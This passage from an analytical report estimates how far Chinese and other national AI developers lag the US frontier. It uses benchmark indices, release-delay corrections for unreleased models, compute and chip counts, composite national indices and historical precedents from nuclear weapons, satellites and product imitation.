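Mistral Medium 3 gives an estimate of the lag for France, a country outside the two leaders. The model came out on 7 May 2025 and has 134.9 points in Epoch AI's table for the end of that year. The frontier had reached about that level in September 2024, so the model was roughly eight months behind at release. The lag could be much longer, because Epoch AI's interval for the score runs from 124.9 to 136.5 points. The lower end is below the score of the original GPT-4, from March 2023, which would make the lag more than two years.

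Mistral was also behind China's DeepSeek, whose R1 model had 139.3 points and had been free to download since January. A French company in May 2025 could therefore run R1 on its own computers, and R1 scored more than four points higher than Mistral's new model. In countries without a frontier developer, the models built there can lag by much longer than the models available to use there.

Britain was at the frontier at the end of 2025 only if Google DeepMind counts as British. But the company's American parent ultimately decides what happens to its models, so a British government could not rely on them in the way the table might suggest.

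South Korea and the Gulf states are harder to place. LG in South Korea and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi build language models, but AISI, CAISI and METR did not include these models in the comparisons described above. An analyst could place them on the ECI using published benchmark scores, but many of those scores would come from the developers.

### Differences among developers in one country

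The phrase "the US lead" can give the impression that American companies are all at about the same level. Epoch AI's scores for the end of 2025 show large differences among them:

| Developer | Country | Model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4 | 147.4 |
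| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-Max | 145.3 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 |

xAI's Grok 4 was 6.6 points behind Gemini 3 Pro but only 2.1 points ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The gap between the first and fourth American developers was about three times the gap between the fourth and the best Chinese developer. Given the margins of error, xAI may not have been ahead of Alibaba.

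The size of the American lead depended on two or three companies. Without Google DeepMind and OpenAI, it would have fallen from 8.7 points to 4.6. China's position depended less on any one company, because its top three developers were within a point of each other and losing Alibaba would have made almost no difference.

By September 2026 this had changed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about 8 points ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on the ECI and 5 points behind the record-holder, Claude Fable 5. Estimates of China's lag had come to depend heavily on Moonshot, and a delay at the company could have lengthened them by months.

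The order of the companies also changes from test to test. In December 2025 results from NIST's CAISI, Claude Opus 4 scored 46.9% on the hacking test Cybench, far below GPT-5 and not far above Kimi K2 Thinking. On another hacking test, CVE-Bench, Opus 4 was slightly ahead of GPT-5, with 66.7% against 65.6%, and Kimi scored 50.5%. Taking each country's best score on each test gives the United States a lead of 33.5 points on Cybench and 16.2 on CVE-Bench, but no single American model had both leads. This method suits a government that can draw on all its country's developers, but a customer who must choose one model gets a smaller advantage on at least one of the tests.

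## Allowing for models that are not public

Published lags are usually the time between two models' release dates. A developer's staff may use a model for weeks or months before its release, and some models are never released.

### The release-delay correction

A developer's release delay is the time between first having a model of a given ability and releasing it. The correction is:

true lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

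Suppose the leader releases a model on 1 March and the follower releases an equally good one on 1 August, so the public lag is five months. If the leader's staff had their model on 1 January and the follower's staff had theirs on 1 July, the release delays were two months and one month, and the true lag is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 months. If the delays had been equal, the true lag would have been the same as the public lag.

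The leader's delay has to be for the older model that the follower has just matched, which may differ from the delay for the leader's newest model. For example, Kimi K3's lag on the ECI is measured from two OpenAI models released in February and March 2026, so the relevant delay is OpenAI's delay for those models, which outsiders don't know.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did publish the date for one important model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), staff could first use an early version on 24 February 2026, 42 days before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's own systems, a step it had never taken before. It also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations.

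The 42 days are still approximate, because most of the published results come from the final version and Anthropic may have reached that level some time after 24 February. In April, Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The public had to wait until 9 June, 105 days after 24 February, for Claude Fable 5, which scores about as high on the ECI as the estimates for Mythos Preview. To measure a lag from 24 February, an analyst can add either 42 days to a lag that starts on 7 April or 105 days to one that starts on 9 June.

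Two comparisons with Chinese models show how much the correction could matter. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and both models have completed AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones. For overall capability, scaling01 put the forward gap at eleven months. With 42 days for Anthropic's delay, the corrected figures are:

| Chinese developer's release delay | Lag on The Last Ones | Forward gap, overall capability |
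|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 months | 12.4 months |
| 2 weeks | 4.2 months | 11.9 months |
| 6 weeks | 3.3 months | 11.0 months |
| 90 days | 1.7 months | 9.4 months |

The public figures are right if the Chinese developer also waits six weeks. The first column of results assumes that the early February version could already have completed the attack, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

### How long Chinese developers wait

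There is very little evidence for choosing between the rows. scaling01 thinks that American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, and that this could add about a month to the gap. In the Mythos Preview example, that would mean a Chinese delay of about 12 days, close to the second row. But this is an informed guess, and scaling01 gives no testing times for either country.

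A company that is behind has good reason to release quickly, because a strong model brings it customers and attention. But a company short of chips may have a model it can't run for many users. Nobody outside Moonshot or DeepSeek knows how good their best unreleased models are.

Even an open-weight developer can release a model before its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a month later. If Chinese companies move towards closed models, they may stop publishing weights altogether. Anyone who tracked only open-weight models would then think China was falling behind, even if its developers were progressing as fast as before.

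### Stronger models inside American companies

According to Mills (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Her Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

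The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. The models' results in mathematics are firmer evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. These results show that the companies had more mathematical ability than they were selling. They don't show how many months ahead the models are in other fields. A company may also give an internal model far more computing power than a customer would pay for.

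Both companies have said that releases may slow down. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could have this effect. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

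A company can also release a model to only some people. In June, Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of its powerful capabilities. On *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the web page for a later version, Anthropic warns that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available carries risks. Outsiders who can test only the general version, with its safeguards on, may underestimate what the developer can do, even on the day of release.

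### When a change in release policy looks like a change in the lead

If the leader starts to withhold its models, the follower seems to catch up even though neither country's progress has changed. Suppose the leader gains one level of capability every month, and the follower reaches each level six months later. At first, both countries release each model one month after reaching its level. From level 13 on, the leader waits four months.

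| Month | Leader's best model, including unreleased | Leader's best released model | Follower's best released model | Public gap | Public lag | True lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Level 13 | Level 12 | Level 6 | 6 levels | 6 months | 6 months |
| 16 | Level 16 | Level 12 | Level 9 | 3 levels | 6 months | 6 months |
| 19 | Level 19 | Level 15 | Level 12 | 3 levels | 6 months | 6 months |
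| 20 | Level 20 | Level 16 | Level 13 | 3 levels | 3 months | 6 months |

The public gap halves within three months. The public lag stays the same until month 20, when the follower first releases a model that matches one the leader had held back for longer, and then the lag halves too. If the leader stopped releasing models, the follower would eventually appear to be ahead. If the leader later released its backlog all at once, it would seem to have made a sudden leap.

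scaling01 thinks something like this was the most likely reason why Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up in July 2026. In this view, Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their best models because the legal position was uncertain for models that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. scaling01 presumed that two of the companies' next models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, had already finished training.

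Withholding can explain much of the very short lag on the Artificial Analysis index, but little of the lag of four to five months on the ECI. On the Artificial Analysis index, the first American model to beat K3 was Fable 5, which came out only 37 days before K3. Mythos Preview would probably have beaten K3 too, and if the index had included it from 7 April, K3 would have been at least 100 days behind. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 Pro passed K3's level 133 days before K3 came out, and before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Counting Mythos Preview from 24 February increases that lag only to 142 days.

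Withholding a model can also slow the follower, because the follower can't train on the model's outputs. The true lag may then grow while the public lag shrinks.

### Delays that do change the lead

A delay in training, unlike a delay in release, means the leader reaches the next level later. News reports do not always distinguish the two. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) describes a decision that in fact postponed the model's training by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend. It was also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. In July, a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Axios' *AI labs face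 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". This is a good argument about Anthropic's position among its American rivals. The national lead changes less because it depends on the country's best model, and OpenAI or Google may reach the next level first.

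Even for one company, a six-week delay in training may set progress back by less than six weeks, because its researchers can keep improving their methods. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which they consider a slight underestimate.

Their model gives more weight to another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. If developers kept this up as AI took over more AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the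 second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that how a company uses an unreleased model can matter more than when it releases it, because a model that speeds up its developer's research can lengthen a lead before release.

### What governments can see

The US government can test some models that the public can't. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some on unreleased frontier models. Experts from other parts of government can take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and outsiders may never see those results.

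A few people outside government have similar access. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to its models to evaluators from METR, the security group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require such evaluators and notes that a White House accord had recommended similar steps. President Trump and six AI companies signed that accord in September. It also covers internal controls and audits, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

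Information about a rival's unreleased models is much harder to get. Intelligence agencies can photograph data centres, trace shipments of chips, intercept messages and recruit informants. This evidence can help set an upper limit on what a rival could have trained, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are used to train a secret model or to serve customers. A military system may be even harder to assess, because its developer may have trained it on classified data and have no reason to run it on a public benchmark.

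Knowing about one country's unreleased models but not the other's can make an estimate worse. Suppose China's released models trail America's by five months and developers in both countries wait two months before release, so the true lag is also five months. American officials who compare their own country's unreleased models with China's released ones will estimate a lag of seven months. Chinese officials who compare their own country's unreleased models with America's released ones will estimate three, so each government will think its country is two months better off than it is.

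Company executives can make the same mistake. Amodei argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But Amodei knows about Anthropic's unreleased models, not those of Moonshot or DeepSeek.

Secrecy can also cause overestimates, because officials who know that a rival hides its work may assume it is hiding something strong. American analysts did this with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, after underestimating the secret Soviet atomic programme in the 1940s. Classification also keeps most outside experts from checking the evidence and lets officials choose to publish only the findings that suit their policy.

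Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the date each American company first used a new model internally. Analysts would then know the leader's release delay, but they would still have to guess the follower's.

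## Estimating from chips, people and money

A second way to estimate a lead is to count the chips, money and skilled people that go into making AI models. Some of these inputs are visible even when the models are secret, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a small city is hard to hide. The counts don't depend on benchmarks or release dates, but converting them into a lead in months requires some strong assumptions.

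### National shares of computing power

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the usual definition, a chip's peak number of operations per second divided by the H100's. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

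According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Estimates from 2025 gave China a slightly larger share:

| Estimate | What it covers | US | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Known clusters of AI chips | about 75% | 15% | 5 |
| RAND, April 2025 | Total AI computing capacity | 77% | 12% | 6.4 |
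| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips since 2022, from customs and production data | 72% | 10% | 7.2 |

The three estimates cover different things, so the rising ratio doesn't prove that China is falling behind. The lists of clusters are also far from complete. The website *US vs China* notes that Epoch AI's list covers only 10 to 20% of global cluster performance, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the list's figures for China as lower bounds.

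Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Smuggled chips are diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI made one estimate from reports of diverted shipments and another from sales by Chinese dealers. The two estimates largely overlapped. Epoch AI concluded that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. If the estimate for the other two thirds is right, the range for smuggling alone puts the total anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9 million, or 9 to 17% of Stanford HAI's world figure.

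Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which is often legal. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that this remote access will amount to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is half as much as China had at home at the end of 2025. These rented chips are counted under the host country if chips are tallied by location, and under the cloud company if they are tallied by owner. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so neither tally shows who is training models on them.

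### China's own chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The average Huawei chip is also much weaker, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's margin of error. The real gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's more mature software gets more performance out of each chip.

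Even the 4% depends on foreign parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to receive data as fast as they can process it, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, about 510,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the other 750,000 will use a slower type. Huawei has also relied on foreign manufacturing. RAND reports that Taiwan's TSMC made about 3 million pieces of silicon for it through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of US export rules, and that these were equivalent to about a million H100s.

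Imports could therefore change China's position faster than its own factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States allowed the export of 3 million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could make at home until at least 2028.

Satellite pictures can be used to check single sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used them to count and measure the cooling units at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They worked out how much heat those units could remove, and from that how much power the computers could draw. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. This gave an estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to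 141,000.

The Huawei Horinger campus is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its cost so far at $6.4 billion. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

### Money and researchers

The gap in spending is larger than the gap in chips. *US vs China*, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* finds that American technology companies have spent more than $865 billion on AI infrastructure since 2022 and Chinese ones roughly $67 billion, a ratio of 13. The biggest American companies will spend about another $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

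Both ratios probably exaggerate the American lead. Private investment excludes government money, and Aberdeen points out that state-backed telecoms companies and many smaller firms do much of China's building, which makes the total hard to track.

A dollar spent on chips also buys different performance in the two countries. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's best chip, but the two offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Chinese buyers therefore get far less for their money on work limited by arithmetic, but may get just as much on work limited by memory bandwidth.

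Researchers are harder to count than chips or dollars. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), following *The Economist*, puts China and the United States well ahead of other countries in top AI researchers, counted by where they work. Counting them by where they grew up would shift many from the American total to the Chinese one. Epoch AI believes the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Pay may be one reason, since a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salary is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

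Access to chips also attracts talent to the United States, Dan Wang argues in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. If he is right, some of the American lead in talent results from the lead in computing power, and an analyst who adds the two together counts the same advantage twice.

### Companies with a tenth of the compute

National totals are a poor guide to how much compute any one developer can use. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. At least one of the two start-ups therefore spent less than a twentieth of what Anthropic did, so the common shorthand "Chinese start-ups have a tenth of the compute" understates the gap for that company. Neither start-up is the strongest Chinese developer, and Alibaba, which owns a large cloud business, may be much better supplied.

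Epoch AI considered three ways a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute might keep up. It could invent better methods faster than they do, but Epoch AI sees no reason to expect this, since experiments need compute too. It could copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can also copy its methods, especially from open-weight models. Or it could distill the leaders' models, which helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it.

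### RAND's case for total compute

In his 2025 RAND commentary, Lennart Heim argued that people were watching the wrong gap, the one between countries' best models. Export controls can hardly stop a country from training one good model, he wrote, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train one. He compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products at once, experiment widely or sell in large volumes.

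Heim suggested thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees". The number a country can employ depends on its compute, so with "roughly 10 times" as much, the United States could have ten times as many working in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. His figures for the two countries' shares of compute, 77% and 12%, give a ratio of only 6.4, but the argument holds with either ratio.

Parrack (2026) makes a similar case in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, using a ratio of nine to one. Parrack argues that a compute advantage turns into a speed advantage as AI improves, because AI systems do more of the research.

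Parrack raises the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. The ownership figures make this less worrying. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, an average of 14% each, which is more than China's whole share on most estimates.

A more serious weakness is that the number of virtual employees also depends on how much compute each one needs. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks that both could do. Price is a poor guide to compute because companies set their own margins, but a difference that large could offset much of a sevenfold lead on tasks the cheaper model can handle. A country may also use its compute poorly. Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier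 developers, and some of what goes elsewhere may add little to national power.

### From a compute ratio to months

Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A company that doubles its chips and also finds a way to train equally good models with half the computing quadruples its effective compute.

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, and the follower always has 1/R as much. The follower will reach the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R times. If that takes L years, then g<sup>L</sup> = R, and so

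L = ln R ÷ ln g

With R = 10 and g = 12, the lag is 2.30 ÷ 2.48 = 0.93 years, or 11 months. If copying triples the follower's efficiency, R falls to 3.3 and the lag to 6 months.

The value g = 12 is an assumption. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, so g = 12 requires methods to become about three times as efficient each year. Stanford HAI's more recent figure for total capacity, 3.3, can replace the 4.1 if it is a better guide to the current pace. With the same threefold gain in efficiency, this makes g about 10 and the lag 12 months without copying and 6 months with it.

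The growth in efficiency is much less certain. If efficiency doubled each year, the lags would be 15 and 8 months, and if it grew fivefold each year, they would be 10 and 5 months.

The choice of R matters as well. With g back at 12, these are the results for several of the ratios above:

| What the ratio compares | R | Lag without copying | Lag if copying triples efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| National compute, US and China | 7.2 | 10 months | 4 months |
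| A frontier company and a Chinese start-up | 10 | 11 months | 6 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 13 months | 7 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 26 | 16 months | 10 months |

The last row comes closest to what an official would want to know about China if it were cut off from foreign chips, though it uses only Huawei to represent the Chinese chip industry and only Nvidia to represent the American one.

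Epoch AI and CAISI measured lags of six to eight months, which mostly fall between the two columns. Wang gives a lead of six to nine months and a compute ratio of about seven. These figures are consistent if Chinese developers get 1.1 to 2 times as much out of each unit of compute.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody has a good measurement of the gain from copying, and g is uncertain too, so an analyst can choose values that produce almost any lag from four months to well over a year. The formula also assumes that effective compute grows at the same rate in both countries and that it alone determines how good each country's best model is.

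A single model can arrive much earlier than its compute would suggest. DeepSeek's R1 had perhaps a tenth of o1's compute, so without copying it should have been 11 months behind. But R1 came out just over four months after o1-preview, which it roughly matched on METR's tasks. To explain the shorter lag, DeepSeek would have had to use its compute about four times as efficiently as OpenAI.

Training time also limits how short the lag can get. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own.

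The formula is more useful for judging how much an error in the inputs matters. Because it uses logarithms, doubling R adds a little over three months to the lag when g is 12. The highest estimate of China's compute, which assumes the most smuggling, is 1.8 times the lowest, and that changes the lag by about three months. Measuring how much copying helps would improve the estimate more than refining the compute figures.

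### Composite national indices

Some organisations combine inputs, results and policies into one score per country. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, built an AI Potential Index from measures of hardware, data, research and the commercial AI sector. It gave the United States 33 points out of 100 and China 17. The Global AI Index, which the news company Tortoise Media began in 2019, ranks countries on investment, innovation and implementation. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool combines dozens of indicators and lets users change the weights.

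A more recent index shows how much those weights matter. Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, scored the two countries on seven dimensions and arrived at 68.1 for the United States and 59.4 for China. These are their scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100 for each dimension:

| Dimension | Weight | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 57 | 52 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 74 | 56 |
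| Technical performance | 15% | 86 | 67 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 60 | 58 |
| AI for science | 10% | 72 | 69 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 89 | 53 |
| Social impact | 10% | 41 | 70 |

Policy and governance, which includes the number of policy documents, contributes 3.6 points to the American lead of 8.7. That is more than technical performance contributes (2.9), although the quality of the models is what most people have in mind when they ask who is ahead. Social impact, where China leads, covers how widely people use and accept AI. Other weights give quite different results:

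| Weights | US | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 68.1 | 59.4 | 8.7 |
| All seven equal | 68.3 | 60.6 | 7.7 |
| No policy and governance | 65.9 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
| Technical performance 50% | 75.5 | 62.3 | 13.2 |
| Social impact 40% | 59.1 | 62.9 | −3.8 |

In each of the last three rows, the other dimensions keep their relative weights. The American lead disappears when the weight on social impact reaches about 31%. Someone who cares mainly about the use of AI could defend that weight as easily as Li and Yin can defend 10%.

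The choice of indicators has a similar effect. Li and Yin cite 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones in 2024. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses a broader list for 2025 and counts 79 Chinese models and 68 American ones. Li and Yin also use patent data, in which China had 69.7% of the world's AI patents, but MUFG notes that Chinese applicants file fewer than a tenth of their patent applications abroad.

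A composite score would have no unit even with perfect data, because chips, investment, models and laws have no common measure. By coincidence, the US lead on Epoch AI's capability index at the end of 2025 was also 8.7 points, but an analyst can convert those points into months because the frontier passed each level on a known date. Li and Yin's index has no such dates, and no future event could show that its 8.7 was too high or too low.

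Adding inputs to outputs also rewards waste. If two countries build equally good models and one spends twice as much, the bigger spender gets the higher score. A sum also lets a country make up for any shortage with more of something else, such as patents or researchers, which is often impossible in practice. For example, China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. Akimitsu explains that gallium accounts for so little of a chip's cost that a higher price would hardly matter, but a manufacturer that can't get any can't make the chip.

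In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) avoid these problems by giving a separate verdict on each of eight layers of the industry. They compare China with the "G7+" rather than the United States alone. China is dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy. The G7+ is dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, and has a slight edge in connectivity. They call AI models a tie, which is generous to China given that its models lag by four to eight months. A reader who disagrees can change that verdict and keep the other seven.

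## How long leads lasted in earlier technologies

Lead estimates based on computing power depend heavily on how much the follower gains from copying, which nobody has measured well for AI. Older technologies have a longer record. Historians know when each country first tested a nuclear bomb or launched a satellite, and economists have measured how quickly companies copy each other's products.

### Bombs, satellites and missiles

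The time to match a result is the interval between the first success and the first comparable success by someone else. For five military and space technologies, with intervals counted from the first country's success, the dates are:

| Technology | First country | Second country | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | US, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 (4.1 years) | Britain, October 1952 (7.2 years) |
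| Two-stage hydrogen bomb of over a megaton, first test | US, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 (3.1 years) | Britain, November 1957 (5.0 years) |
| Satellite, first launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | US, January 1958 (4 months) | France, November 1965 (8.1 years) |
| ICBM, first full-range test | Soviet Union, August 1957 | US, November 1958 (1.3 years) | China, May 1980 (22.7 years) |
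| Fifth-generation stealth fighter, entry into service | US, 2005 | China, 2017 (about 12 years) | Russia, 2020 (about 15 years) |

Some of these intervals depend on what counts as comparable. The Soviet Union tested a simpler and much weaker hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after the American test. Counting that bomb as a match shortens the interval from three years to nine months.

The intervals also depend on when the follower started. The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik because it had been planning one since 1955, so those four months do not measure how long it takes to copy a satellite. The Soviet atomic bomb is a better test of copying. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and tested a bomb less than three years later. Stalin ordered a full-scale effort in August 1945, and his scientists needed four years, even though spies had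 given them details of the American design. Copying did not make up for the damage the war had done to their country.

China tested a hydrogen bomb 32 months after its first fission bomb, a step that took the United States more than seven years. This difference overstates the follower's advantage, because President Truman did not order a full American effort until January 1950, 33 months before the American hydrogen bomb test. China also overtook France, which tested its first fission bomb almost five years before China did but its first hydrogen bomb 14 months after China's.

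Third countries usually took much longer, partly because many did not try. Britain and France could probably have built ICBMs before 1980, but chose to put their long-range missiles on submarines.

A follower is also still far behind the leader when it first succeeds. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States already had more than 100. Similarly, a follower that matches an AI result once may be unable to offer that capability to many users.

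### How quickly companies copy products

Companies copy each other far more often than countries copy bombs, so the evidence on products depends less on a few famous cases. Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, and two colleagues collected data from companies on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. According to Mansfield's *R&D and Innovation* (1984), imitating a product on average cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. The costs covered everything from applied research to building a factory and starting to market the product. The time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale.

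The innovator's lead depends on when the imitator starts as well as how fast it works. In 1985 Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how soon rivals find out about new technology. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. Details of how the product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

A simple formula can combine the two studies. Suppose the innovator needs D years to develop a product, and the imitator starts s years after the innovator and needs 0.7 × D years. The innovator's lead is then

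s + 0.7D − D = s − 0.3D

For a product that takes three years to develop, this gives:

| When the imitator starts | s | Innovator's lead |
|---|---|---|
| When it hears of the decision | 1.5 years | 7 months |
| When the product goes on sale | 3 years | 2.1 years |
| A year later, when it knows the details | 4 years | 3.1 years |

An equally skilled imitator could therefore be seven months or three years behind. In this example, hiding its plans until the launch adds a year and a half to the innovator's lead, which is more than it gains by hiding the details for a year afterwards. Products differ widely from the averages, so the formula is a rough guide at best.

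Legal protection seldom prevented copying for long. Mansfield reports that competitors imitated about 60% of the patented innovations in the sample within four years. Firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of 33 products, though patents mattered more for drugs.

Firms take longer to use a rival's idea than to hear about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how ideas spread and found that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Science spread faster from universities, whose researchers have strong reasons to publish. AI researchers have also published many of their methods, and a company that stopped publishing could expect its ideas to spread more slowly.

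Competitors have also become much quicker to enter new markets. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) covers 46 major product innovations in the United States. Around 1900, the innovator had the market to itself for an average of almost 33 years. For products introduced between 1967 and 1986, the average was 3.4 years. Agarwal and Gort attribute the change mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and partly to the growth of markets.

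The interval halved about every 24 years. If the trend had continued, the interval would now be a little under a year, but forty years is a long way to extend a trend based on 46 products. A competitor may also enter a market with a much worse product than the leader's.

### How long countries take to adopt a technology

Studies of adoption measure when a country starts using a technology, which it can do without being able to make it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption dates for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

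Old records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so economists infer the date from later data. They plot a measure of use over time, such as telephone lines relative to the size of the economy. The curves for different countries have roughly the same shape, but a curve lies further to the right if the technology arrived later and lower if the country uses it less intensively.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) used this method on 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found that poor countries' adoption lags were converging with those of rich countries, but the gap in how intensively they used the technologies had widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these patterns would have multiplied the income gap between the two groups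 by 2.9 between 1820 and 2000. The actual gap grew by a factor of 3.9.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to newer technologies. Their results include:

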